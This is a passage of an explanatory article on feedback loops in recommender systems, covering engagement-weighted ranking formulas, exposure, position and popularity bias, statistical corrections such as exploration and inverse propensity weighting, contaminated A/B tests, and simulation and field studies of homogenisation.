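# Feedback loops in recommender systems and the deliberate correction of engagement objectives

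## What does a recommender system optimise, and how does it learn?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query and can show a list as soon as a person opens an app. Amazon launched the first widely known large system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

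Most large platforms now rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven of them. Engagement means the user actions that a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The same records train the next version of the system, which creates a feedback loop where what the system recommends affects what it later learns. Platforms also intervene in this loop, sometimes in ways that work against engagement. Understanding what an intervention changes requires knowing which parts of a feed a machine learns and which parts people set.

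### From upload to screen

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a primer by a working group from universities, industry and civil society, divides an uploaded item's route to a viewer into four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

In moderation, the platform checks the video against its rules and removes it from the pool if it breaks them. The other stages begin when a viewer opens the app. Candidate generation is a fast, rough search that cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. Some candidates come from accounts the viewer follows. Others come from a similarity search, which represents users and posts as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions and retrieves the posts nearest to the viewer's point. On Facebook, about 500 posts remain after this step, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

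Ranking is the slow and careful part. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this viewer, at this moment, will play it, like it, reply to it, share it, hide it or report it. Facebook runs more than 100 such prediction models, fed by thousands of input signals, by the company's own account in Meta's *Ranking and Content*. A ranking formula then turns the predictions into one number:

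score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

The system adds up one term for each action and sorts the candidates by the total. An unwelcome action, such as a report, can carry a negative weight, so a post likely to provoke one ranks lower. Cunningham and colleagues write that the core of the formula in practice is typically a weighted sum of this kind, often with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

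Re-ranking compares the surviving posts with one another, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen. Filters run before and after scoring. In the January 2026 version of the code behind X's For You feed, the first set drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked accounts, and the second removes deleted posts, spam and gore. The bicycle video appears if it gets through these steps with a high enough score.

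### Learned probabilities and chosen weights

The model learns to estimate these probabilities from data. To predict whether a viewer will like the bicycle video, it in effect looks at how similar people have responded to similar posts, so nobody at the company has to know that this viewer owns a bicycle. During training, software compares the model's predictions with what users did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. A new video has no history, so the model relies mostly on its topic and description at first, then more on viewers' behaviour as records accumulate. The predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which attributes these systems' power to their accuracy across large numbers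 of people.

According to Milli, Pierson and Garg's *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), employees typically choose the weights using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. When Twitter, now X, released its ranking code in 2023, it had to publish the weights separately. Staff changed them too often to store them in the code, as Narayanan noted in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

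An example with invented figures shows how much a feed's ranking depends on these weights. The feed has two candidates, a friend's holiday photograph and a provocative post about politics, and its formula counts only likes and replies. A like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
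| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Political post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The photograph ranks first when replies have the lower weight, and the political post ranks first when they have the higher one. The order changes once a reply counts for more than five likes, without any further training of the model. Both feeds can be described as maximising engagement.

To optimise for engagement, someone has to decide which actions count and how much each one counts. Edelson makes a similar point in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (2025), which draws on a review of patents, leaked documents and academic papers about five platforms. For example, designers trade off active use against passive use. Intense experiences, pleasant or not, tend to end a session sooner, so a platform that maximises viewing time also tends to recommend calmer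 material.

In some newer systems, a neural network produces the final score directly, so there is no visible weighted sum. The platform still chooses the weights, but they are built into the training labels. As the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the design, the platform assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour, such as a follow or a like, and then trains the network to predict that value.

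Platforms would often like to find the weights that keep most users coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this from data. Experiments have to be so large and so long that a company can try only a few combinations of weights, and estimates from ordinary usage records mix the effect of the weights with the effect of unobserved differences between users.

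Milli and colleagues approach the problem from theory. They call a behaviour value-faithful to the degree that a user is more likely to perform it on an item they value more than on one they value less. If producers do not try to game the system, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

weight of behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness of behaviour ÷ variance of its prediction

An informative action may therefore deserve less weight than a less informative one if it is so rare that the model predicts it badly. The rule is useful, but it depends on a chosen definition of value, in this case what the user would value on reflection. A company that defined value as advertising income would get different weights from the same mathematics.

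It is also ambiguous to say that a platform "maximises" something. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels: the goals of the whole company, such as revenue or daily users; a team's targets over six to twelve months; the measurements used to decide whether to launch a feature after a test of a week or two; and the terms in the ranking formula. These levels may differ. A company can aim to keep its users into next year and still rank items by predicted clicks, because clicks are what it can predict.

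### Why engagement became the usual target

That mismatch largely explains why engagement dominates. A platform may want advertising revenue, loyal users or a healthy public debate, but nobody has a good way to trace these outcomes back to a single recommendation, so they do not help a system choose between two videos in a fraction of a second. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post shown.

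Engagement data is also plentiful, especially implicit feedback, which a system infers from ordinary use, such as a video watched to the end, a pause or a quick swipe past. Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as a star rating or a press of "not interested". The boundary varies, as Meta classes likes and comments as explicit, while many researchers reserve the word for ratings. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. YouTube's researchers said in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed views. Netflix, which once tried to predict star ratings, also came to rely more on what people watched.

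Platforms also have a financial reason to optimise for engagement. When people spend more time on a platform, they see more advertisements and generate more data for targeting those advertisements. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Investors watch the same figures. In its results for 2025, Meta listed its ability to maintain engagement and its reliance on advertising revenue among the factors that could affect its performance. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* attributes a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of that year to better recommendations.

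STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a white paper for courts, goes as far as to define these feeds as products built to maximise time and advertising revenue. That is a fair account of the incentive but too simple as an account of the engineering. As Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), subscription services have to keep their subscribers and do not profit from each extra hour, and even services that live on advertising often choose content and advertisements with separate systems that pursue different objectives. Their own definition of engagement is a careful one: behaviours in the normal course of use that designers think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. On the platform's side the correlation looks solid. Several companies told the 2024 workshop that users whom they had assigned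 to a roughly chronological feed spent substantially less time there and returned less often, for months or years. (The comparison was with the full production feed, which contains much besides engagement.)

### The loop in four steps

With these parts in place the feedback loop is easy to describe.

1. Show: the system picks a few posts out of many and puts them in front of a user.
2. Respond: the user watches some, likes one, and scrolls past the rest.
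3. Record: the platform logs each post together with what the user did.
4. Retrain: the company updates the model on the new records, and the updated model picks the next posts.

Chen, Dong and colleagues draw the same loop in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the technical literature, with arrows from user to data, from data to model, and from model back to user. They stress that the resulting data are observational. The previous model chose which posts to show, rather than drawing them at random, and users can respond only to what they see. The resulting distortion in the data is called exposure bias.

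The speed of the feedback loop depends on the platform. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the loop and criticises earlier simulations for leaving out retraining and relying on ratings, since real platforms retrain often and learn mostly from implicit feedback. Recommendations can also change before the model is retrained, because its inputs include the user's recent actions. Someone who watches a bicycle repair video to the end at breakfast may get more repair videos by lunch.

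In either case the loop updates the probabilities but does not change the weights. If a reply counts as much as ten likes, each pass through the loop can make the system better at finding posts that draw replies, but the loop never tests whether replies are worth optimising for.

### Two kinds of correction

A recommender system can therefore fail in two separate ways. Its predictions may be inaccurate because of how the data were generated, or it may be optimising the wrong goal even though its predictions are excellent.

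A statistical correction changes how a company collects or weights its data so that the system predicts behaviour more accurately. Suppose a user engaged with the first, third and sixth posts in a feed of ten. That partly reflects the user's taste and partly the habit of paying more attention to posts near the top, so a model that doesn't account for position will overrate the first post. Engineers can estimate the effect of position and remove it, or show some posts at random to learn about ones the model would not have selected. These corrections don't change the system's objective. If people reliably click on a misleading headline, an unbiased model will predict those clicks correctly, and a ranking formula based only on clicks will put the headline first.

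An objective correction is a deliberate change to what people ask the system to maximise, which they choose themselves rather than learn from engagement. They may cut the weight on replies, or add a non-engagement signal, such as a survey answer or a judgement of an item's quality. They usually do this because users' revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what users do, differ from their stated preferences, which users report when asked. The two can differ even over a single post. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) mentions the user who replies to a post because it has made them angry.

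Correcting an objective tends to require statistical modelling too. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used survey questions about individual items. Only a small fraction of users ever see such a question, so a company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, much as it predicts clicks. One platform reported a correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which makes the predictions a weak guide to any one person's view of any one post. A company can therefore choose a better objective and still optimise for it poorly.

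A change that staff make by hand is not always an objective correction. If they adopt whichever weights produced the most time spent in an A/B test, they are still selecting for engagement, so the change is not an objective correction in any useful sense. Engineers can test a statistical correction against behaviour that they kept out of the training data, but they can test an objective correction this way, such as ranking a survey answer above a click, only if they have already chosen a further goal to measure it by.

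## How do recommendations distort the data the next model learns from?

Earlier models chose what users could respond to, so a platform's logs are a biased sample of its users' tastes. This can cause problems even when everyone has acted reasonably, as the following invented example shows.

### Two equally good videos

Suppose videos A and B each have a true click rate of 10%. The platform shows each video ten times, and A gets 2 clicks while B gets none. The difference is due to luck. A video with a 10% click rate has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of getting no clicks from ten viewers.

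The system now estimates a click rate of 20% for A and 0% for B. If it always shows the video with the higher estimate, it will show A from then on. Over a million more records, A's estimate will drift down towards 10% and become very precise, but it can never fall to 0% because A already has two clicks. B's estimate will stay at 0%, however many records accumulate, because B never gets an eleventh showing.

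If the system overrates a video, it keeps showing it and the new records correct the mistake, but if it underrates one, it stops collecting the records that would reveal the mistake. A real model would do better than this one because it would also use B's topic and the records of similar videos, but the asymmetry remains wherever an item's estimate determines whether the system gathers more data about it.

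### Exposure and position

What happened to B is a clear case of exposure bias. The problem gets worse when a model learns only from positive signals such as clicks, because engineers then often have to treat a missing click as evidence that the viewer disliked the item. The viewer may have disliked the video, or may never have been shown it. Chen and colleagues list several factors besides the old model that determine what people see, including their searches, friends and location, and the item's popularity. A platform that logs every video it shows can distinguish ignored videos from unseen ones, but it still has no responses to the unseen ones.

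People pay more attention to the top of a feed, and this position bias distorts the records of items that the system does show. Suppose two posts each draw a click from 10% of the people who look at them, but everyone looks at the first slot and only half look at the fifth. The logged click rate will be 10% for the post in the first slot and 5% for the post in the fifth. A model trained on these raw figures rates the first post twice as highly and puts it on top again, where it collects still more clicks.

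If 5% of users click on an item in the fifth slot, and engineers know that only half of users look at that slot, they can divide 5% by 0.5 to recover the true rate of 10%. But some users also click on the top item because they trust the ranking. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual corrections for position don't model this trust, so they can leave the top item overrated.

### Popularity and the Pólya urn

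Some items are popular because they are good, cheap or well advertised. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, call this the natural bias in the data and do not regard it as a fault of the recommender. Recommending popular items can be sensible, for instance when the system knows nothing about a new user. Popularity bias begins when a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Users' responses to those recommendations then go back into the training data.

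Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, put this growth into a short formula. Let N be the number of interactions in the data and P the average popularity of the items in them. The recommended items are more popular than that by a margin θ, and users accept K of the recommendations. After retraining, the average is:

new P = P + Kθ ÷ (N + K)

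Suppose a dataset has 1,000 interactions with items whose average popularity is 50, and the recommender suggests items whose popularity exceeds that average by a margin of 11. If users accept 100 recommendations, the average rises to 51. If the recommender adds the same margin again, its next recommendations will average 62 instead of 61. The increase per round is small, but nothing in the formula reverses it.

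The formula assumes that the margin stays positive, so Mansoury and colleagues also ran a simulation. They used MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, and put three recommendation algorithms through 20 rounds of recommending, recording and retraining. The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds for all three. However, the simulated users chose films only by their rank in the list, so they couldn't turn down a popular film that didn't interest them, as real people can.

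The simplest model of this kind of feedback is the Pólya urn, from probability theory. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the colours stand for two videos and the balls for past clicks, each draw is a new click, and each video's chance of getting it equals its share of past clicks. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three.

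The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one colour ends up with more than three quarters of the urn. The two videos differ only in their luck in the early draws. That luck has a permanent effect, but the urn does not magnify it on average, since a video with 60% of past clicks has a 60% chance of getting the next one.

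Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a mathematical review, shows how a published recommender model reduces to a more general urn when there are only one user and two items. If a and b are the past clicks on A and B, then:

chance that the next click goes to A = a^q ÷ (a^q + b^q)

The exponent q measures the strength of the popularity bias, and a value of 1 gives Pólya's urn. Suppose A has 60 of the first 100 clicks. Its chance of the next one is 60% if q is 1, about 69% if q is 2, and about 55% if q is 0.5. Over time, the two videos' shares even out if q is below 1, but if q is above 1, one of them eventually gets every further click.

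So the harm depends on how steeply a system rewards popularity and whether the items are equally appealing. Suppose viewers click on A more readily than on B whenever they see it, and the system shows each video in proportion to its past clicks. Then the share of A, the better video, approaches 100% regardless of the early draws, though this may take a long time if the difference is small. If the system rewards popularity more steeply than that (q above 1), a worse video with a lucky start can win permanently.

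The urn model leaves out a great deal. Franchini notes that the full recommender model, in which users with similar histories influence one another's recommendations, does not reduce to a single share. *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies* (2009), which discusses the urn as a model of suggested labels on a website, objects that it reinforces existing labels but never adds new ones. A video platform constantly receives new items, which have the least data.

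### The dependence stated formally

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe the general case that these examples share. Write Aₜ for the recommendations in round t, Rₜ for users' responses to them, and Mₜ for the model that the platform fits after that round. Each round then has three steps:

Mₜ₋₁ = model fitted to (A₁, R₁), …, (Aₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁)

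Aₜ is drawn from P(Aₜ | Mₜ₋₁)

Rₜ depends on Aₜ and on users' true preferences

The data from round t therefore depend on all earlier recommendations and on the responses to them. The common practice is to pool the rounds and train on them as if they were independent, which amounts to assuming that:

P(R₁, …, Rₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ) = P(R₁ | A₁) × … × P(Rₜ | Aₜ)

According to Krauth and colleagues, this holds only if the recommendations are completely random. Otherwise, the items a person saw carry information about that person. Most people who see a horror film in round five responded well to horror in rounds one to four, so their responses to the film are a poor guide to what everyone else would think of it.

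### Testing a new system on old data

The same problem affects how engineers compare models before release. In an offline evaluation, they hide part of the logs, have a new model predict or rank items for each user, and check the results against what the users did. This is much cheaper and safer than a live test.

Suppose the old system showed a user video A and the user clicked. One candidate model recommends A to this user, and another recommends B, which the user would have liked just as much but never saw. The logs contain a success for the first model and nothing for the second. An evaluation that counts matches with the logs therefore favours models that choose what the old system chose, and a model that recommends good videos the old system missed can score worse.

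Chen and colleagues show that when some responses are more likely than others to be logged, the average error over the logged responses is a biased estimate of the average error over all users and items. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a related effect in which precision, the share of recommended items that turn out to be hits, can favour algorithms that recommend popular items to everybody. Very few of the 123 papers on popularity bias that they reviewed tested anything with real users or in the field, so much of the research on correcting the bias relies on evaluations that the bias can distort.

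### Exploration

The direct remedy is to collect the missing data. Exploration means showing some items that the model does not rank highest, in order to learn about them. The simplest rule uses a small probability ε:

with probability 1 − ε, show the item with the highest estimate; with probability ε, show another item at random

The example has only one other item, B, so if ε is 5%, about 50 of the next 1,000 showings go to B and produce about 5 clicks. With the first ten showings, that makes 5 clicks in 60, an estimate of about 8%. This estimate could easily be off by three or four percentage points, but it is no longer stuck at zero, and every further showing improves it.

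Exploration loses no clicks here because the two videos are equally good. If B's true click rate were 2%, the 50 showings would produce about one click, whereas A would have produced five. A platform with billions of videos can't give each of them 5% of its traffic, so engineers use methods that direct exploration to the items whose click rates are least certain. In Thompson sampling, for example, the system keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value at random from each range and ranks the items by those values. A video with little data has a wide range, so the system occasionally draws a high value for it and shows it. If few people click, the range narrows around a low figure and the video stops appearing.

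### Inverse propensity weighting

Even with some exploration, the logs contain far more about A than about B. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this afterwards. An item's propensity is the probability that its response enters the data, which in this example is the probability that the system shows it. Each response then counts in inverse proportion:

weighted clicks = Σ (1 ÷ probability that the system showed the item), summed over all clicks

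Each click on B counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, so 5 clicks become 100. Each click on A counts 1/0.95 times, so A's 95 or so clicks also become about 100. This is the expected number of clicks for each video if it had been shown all 1,000 times.

Dividing clicks by showings would have given the same answer here, but weighting becomes necessary when the chance of seeing an item differs between people. For example, a system might have 1,000 cyclists, 20% of whom would click on a bicycle repair video, and 1,000 other users, 2% of whom would. The system shows the video to half the cyclists and 5% of the others, and records 101 clicks in 550 showings, a click rate of 18%. With weights, the 100 clicks from cyclists count twice and the single click from the others counts 20 times, which gives 220 clicks for 2,000 people, or the correct average of 11%.

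The same idea repairs offline evaluation. Chen and colleagues compare a recommendation to a medical treatment: doctors see how patients fared on the drug they took, and not how they would have fared on another. The corrected measure of a model's error is:

estimated error = (1 ÷ number of user–item pairs) × Σ (error on a pair ÷ probability of observing that pair), summed over the observed pairs

This estimate is right on average if the probabilities are right, but any single estimate can be far off. In the two-video example, each click on B adds 20 to its weighted total, so the total would typically be off from the true value of 100 by about 45. A's total would typically be off by about 10. If the platform reserved only 0.5% of showings for B, each click would count 200 times, and B would get no clicks in about six trials out of ten.

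If the system can never show B, the method fails because B's weight would be 1 divided by zero. A system that sorts items by score has this problem with almost its whole catalogue. Weighting can make a small amount of exploration much more useful, but it can't work without any.

### Causal adjustment

Standard weighting methods treat the data as a single batch, but a recommender retrains repeatedly, and Krauth and colleagues designed their method for this setting. They start by distinguishing how people who happen to have seen an item respond to it, written P(R | A = a), from how people would respond if someone made the system show it to them regardless of their history, written P(R | do(A = a)). A recommender needs the second quantity, but ordinary training estimates the first.

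To get from one to the other, an analyst normally has to account for everything that affects both who sees an item and how they respond. In a recommender, Krauth and colleagues argue, the past can influence the next recommendation only through the fitted model. The platform has that model, so it can calculate the probability with which it made each recommendation. The corrected training procedure chooses the model that maximises:

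Σ over rounds s of [ log-probability of the responses Rₛ under the model ÷ P(Aₛ | Mₛ₋₁) ]

This is inverse propensity weighting with the weights taken from the state of the model at the time of each recommendation. On its own, the weighting requires every possible recommendation to have some chance of occurring in every round. Many systems violate this condition by design, for instance by never recommending the same film twice to one person. The full method, which Krauth and colleagues call CAFL, fills such gaps with the same user's response to the same item from a round in which the recommendation was possible. This works only if people's responses do not change over time, recommending one item does not alter the responses to others in the same round, and every pairing of user and item was possible at some point. The method therefore cannot fill the gaps for a video that the system has excluded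 from the start.

The evidence for CAFL comes from simulations. In two simulated environments it predicted ratings more accurately than the same algorithm without the correction, though a model trained on randomly chosen items still did better in most cases. In a further comparison with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reached 1.90. The simulated system in that comparison explored a great deal. It gave each of a user's 100 top-ranked items ten times the chance of any other item, which means that nearly half of its recommendations came from outside the top 100. The result says little about how the method would perform on a feed that explores much less. (The simulations also measured whether users' recommendations became more alike, with mixed results.)

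### What exploration is worth on a real platform

Exploration is hard to justify inside a company because its drawbacks are immediate and its benefits are delayed. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or negative effects on engagement. The researchers, all at Google or Google DeepMind, ran a series of longer and more elaborate tests on an unnamed short-form video platform with billions of users.

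In one test, the researchers divided both the users and the videos between two arms, so that each group of users could see only its own group's videos. One arm used the normal system. The other reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, and removed each video from those slots once it had received a set number of positive interactions. In the arm with reserved slots, 58.5% more videos went on to pass 1,000 positive interactions within a week without further help. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the thresholds of 10,000, 1 million and 10 million. The normal system had evidently been overlooking videos that could attract very large audiences, as the system in the example overlooked B.

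To test whether users are happier when more videos succeed, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. When a larger share was hidden, fewer people had a satisfying interaction on the platform each day, as predicted by a model of survey answers, and the drop grew over time. This is only indirect evidence, because removing random videos is different from adding the ones that exploration discovers.

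In another test, the researchers trained one copy of the model on logs from an exploring arm and another on logs from a normal arm. They then served both models through the same non-exploring system, so only the training data differed. The model trained on the exploring arm's logs made less uncertain predictions and led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. This is good evidence that a purely exploiting system degrades its own training data enough to leave users worse off, although it comes from one company's study of its own product.

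### How the loop contaminates A/B tests

The Google team had to keep the logs separate because the usual A/B test would have hidden the effect. In a normal test, each group of users sees recommendations from a different system, but both systems train on the same pool of data. Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

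Imagine a test between a system that always shows the video that appears best and one that also shows some unproven videos. Data from the exploring system reveal that B is good. Both systems train on the shared data, so after the next retraining the other system starts to recommend B too. It may score higher in the test because it gets the benefit of exploration without the losses from showing unproven videos. If the company then adopts it for everyone, no exploring system remains to produce these discoveries.

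Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data between the systems being tested can reverse the result. They measure a system by its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with always showing the best item. In their model, when a system that never explores runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the length of the test. When it shares data with a system that explores, its regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test lasts, so the worse system appears to be the better one. Sharing data does not change which system wins if the worse one does badly because it explores too much.

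Companies already release changes by moving users to a new system in stages, and Li and colleagues also propose a check that uses this process. If average performance across all users declines as more of them move to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong system. The paper's proofs concern simplified systems that choose repeatedly from a fixed set of options.

A field test offers some evidence that this contamination happens. Brennan and colleagues, most of them at Google, analysed a test on a large recommender in which 25% of countries received a system that promoted recently published content, while the rest kept the old system. Consumption of recent content also rose in the untreated countries whose users watched much the same content as users in the treated countries. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous, but shared training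 data would produce the same pattern.

They compare three ways of designing a cleaner test, each with a price:

- Training each system only on data from its own users removes the leak, but both systems then learn from less data, and this may hurt one more than the other.
- Dividing the items as well as the users, as Su and colleagues did, also leaves each system with a smaller catalogue to recommend from.
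- Assigning whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to one system or the other keeps most of the data together. Some influence still crosses between clusters, and the results are less precise.

All three designs reduced the bias in Brennan and colleagues' simulations. Without any of them, the test exaggerated how often users accepted a system's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases. Companies still have reason to accept the contamination because they run many tests at once, and Li and colleagues note that storing and training separate models for each test would not scale.

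### The limit of statistical correction

All of these methods improve the estimate of how people will respond. Krauth and colleagues formally describe the rule that turns those estimates into recommendations as a separate component, which the platform specifies in advance. The rule can aim for the highest predicted ratings, more consumption or more variety, and the causal adjustment works the same way for each. Su and colleagues likewise had to choose a measure of whether exploration had succeeded, and they chose predicted satisfaction.

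A system that ranks by engagement therefore still maximises engagement, even if the distortion in its data is perfectly corrected. If misleading headlines draw the most clicks, exploration will probably help the system find them sooner.

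## What do simulations and field studies show about feedback effects?

In theory, the feedback loop favors items that got early attention by chance and can steer different users towards the same items. The size of these effects in practice is harder to establish because researchers outside the companies can rarely watch a platform retrain its model for months, so many study simulated users instead. Most simulations find that the loop narrows what users consume in some way. Experiments with real people give more mixed results, partly because they are short and measure other outcomes.

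### Retraining in a simulated community

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, built a simulation that much of the later work draws on. It has 100 users with fixed tastes and ten new items in every round. Each user must choose exactly one item per round and can never choose the same item twice. Users know in advance almost all of what an item is worth to them (98% on average), but they also favour items near the top of the list. Each picks the item with the highest value of:

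known value × (position in the list)^−0.8

At position ten the multiplier is about 0.16, so a user will choose the tenth item over the first only if they value it more than six times as much.

Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the items. Four were recommendation methods that used overall popularity, the items' attributes, the choices of a user's friends, or matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. The other two were a random order and an ideal recommender that used everyone's true preferences. In one version of the simulation, each system trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

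The main outcome was homogenisation, the process by which different users come to consume more similar items. The researchers paired each user with the one whom the system considered most similar, and calculated:

overlap = items that both users consumed ÷ items that at least one of them consumed

If two users have each consumed 20 items, 10 of them in common, their overlap is 10 items out of 30 distinct ones, or a third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the overlap the same pair had under the ideal recommender.

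After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level and kept growing under every system except the random one, but users gained nothing from the extra similarity. This suggests that retraining causes much of the homogenisation, although the systems that retrained also started with fewer rounds of data, which may explain some of the difference.

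The users who lost most relative to the ideal recommender tended to be those whose consumption had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a model with only a few dimensions represents unusual tastes badly and so pushes people who have them towards the majority.

Mansoury and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 20-round simulation with film ratings. Women made up 28% of the users and had supplied a quarter of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's records changed more than the mix in men's, and it moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Only the system's records changed, because the simulated women had fixed rules of choice and no tastes that could change.

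### The diversity paradox

Several studies have reported that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Both can happen at once because a recommender can introduce a thousand readers to the same novel, which is new to each of them. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, an early theoretical paper on sales, made this point. Other studies, however, have found that individual consumption also narrows.

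Barlacchi and colleagues tried to explain the conflict with a more realistic simulation. Its main setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing alone. A user who chooses alone draws on a pool in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own regular choices, and 20% are unfamiliar items picked at random. The recommender retrains every month for two simulated years. The team tested eight algorithms at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm.

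The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on very few. The individual version covers only items the person has consumed at least once. A listener who plays two artists 50 times each scores 0, while one who plays a favourite 91 times and nine other artists once each scores 0.81. The second listener counts as less diverse despite having heard five times as many artists.

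| Comparison | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity after two years, at higher adoption rates | Similar or slightly higher | Much higher |
| Individual diversity over time, at any one adoption rate | Falls | Falls |
| Concentration of all consumption, at higher adoption rates | Rises, by up to a third | Changes little |
| Overlap between users, at higher adoption rates | More than doubles under three algorithms | Rises by 15% at most |

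The first two rows can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In an invented example, the average Gini coefficient rises over two years from 0.50 to 0.60 among people who ignore recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 among people who follow them. A researcher who compares the groups only at the end will conclude that recommendations make consumption more diverse, while one who follows either group through time will see its consumption narrow. Barlacchi and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The adoption rate mainly affected how diverse users' consumption was at the start, and individual diversity then fell month after month under all eight algorithms.

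They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the recommender cannot be the only cause in the simulation, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of 0%, when users ignored the recommendations completely. The rule for how users choose alone also creates a feedback loop, since four-fifths of the pool consists of items that are already popular with everyone or with that user.

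Comparing outcomes at different adoption rates gives better evidence of what the recommender does, and on the Amazon data some of the differences are large. Under the algorithm with the strongest effect, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption went from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, the most popular tracks gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came mostly from people who already listened to them. The same algorithm seems able to have different effects in a shop and on a music service.

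### Recommenders built on language models

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) ran a similar loop with recommenders that use large language models. In some, the language model writes a profile of each user or invents extra interactions to fill gaps in the training data. In others, it picks the recommendations. They took one system of each kind through five rounds of recommending and retraining, using data on films, books and local businesses.

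The two systems that trained on material from a language model recommended more popular items than users had actually chosen, and this gap generally widened over the rounds. The third system, which let the model pick, had little or no such bias, but 4% of the films and 13% of the businesses it recommended did not exist. Retraining did not correct mistakes of this kind. For example, when the researchers had a model guess users' occupations from their film histories, it was wrong about 93% of the time in the first round and no better in the last.

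By default, the simulated users accepted every recommendation, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test. When the researchers instead drew half of the new interactions from people's real histories, the biases weakened. On the film data, recall (the share of relevant items that the system recommended) had fallen by up to 6% over the five rounds in the default setup, but it rose by 24% when half of the new interactions were real. The worst results therefore depend on users accepting every recommendation. The system that picked items directly also ran on OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, so its rate of invented items is weak evidence about current models.

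### A live ranking with human participants

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested a feedback loop with real people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They showed each of 1,534 Americans ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one article and reported whether they would like or share it. These responses changed the order of the articles for the next participant.

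In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and only clicks counted. In the other version, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate rankings, and likes and shares counted heavily:

click alone = 1 point; click followed by a like or share = 101 points

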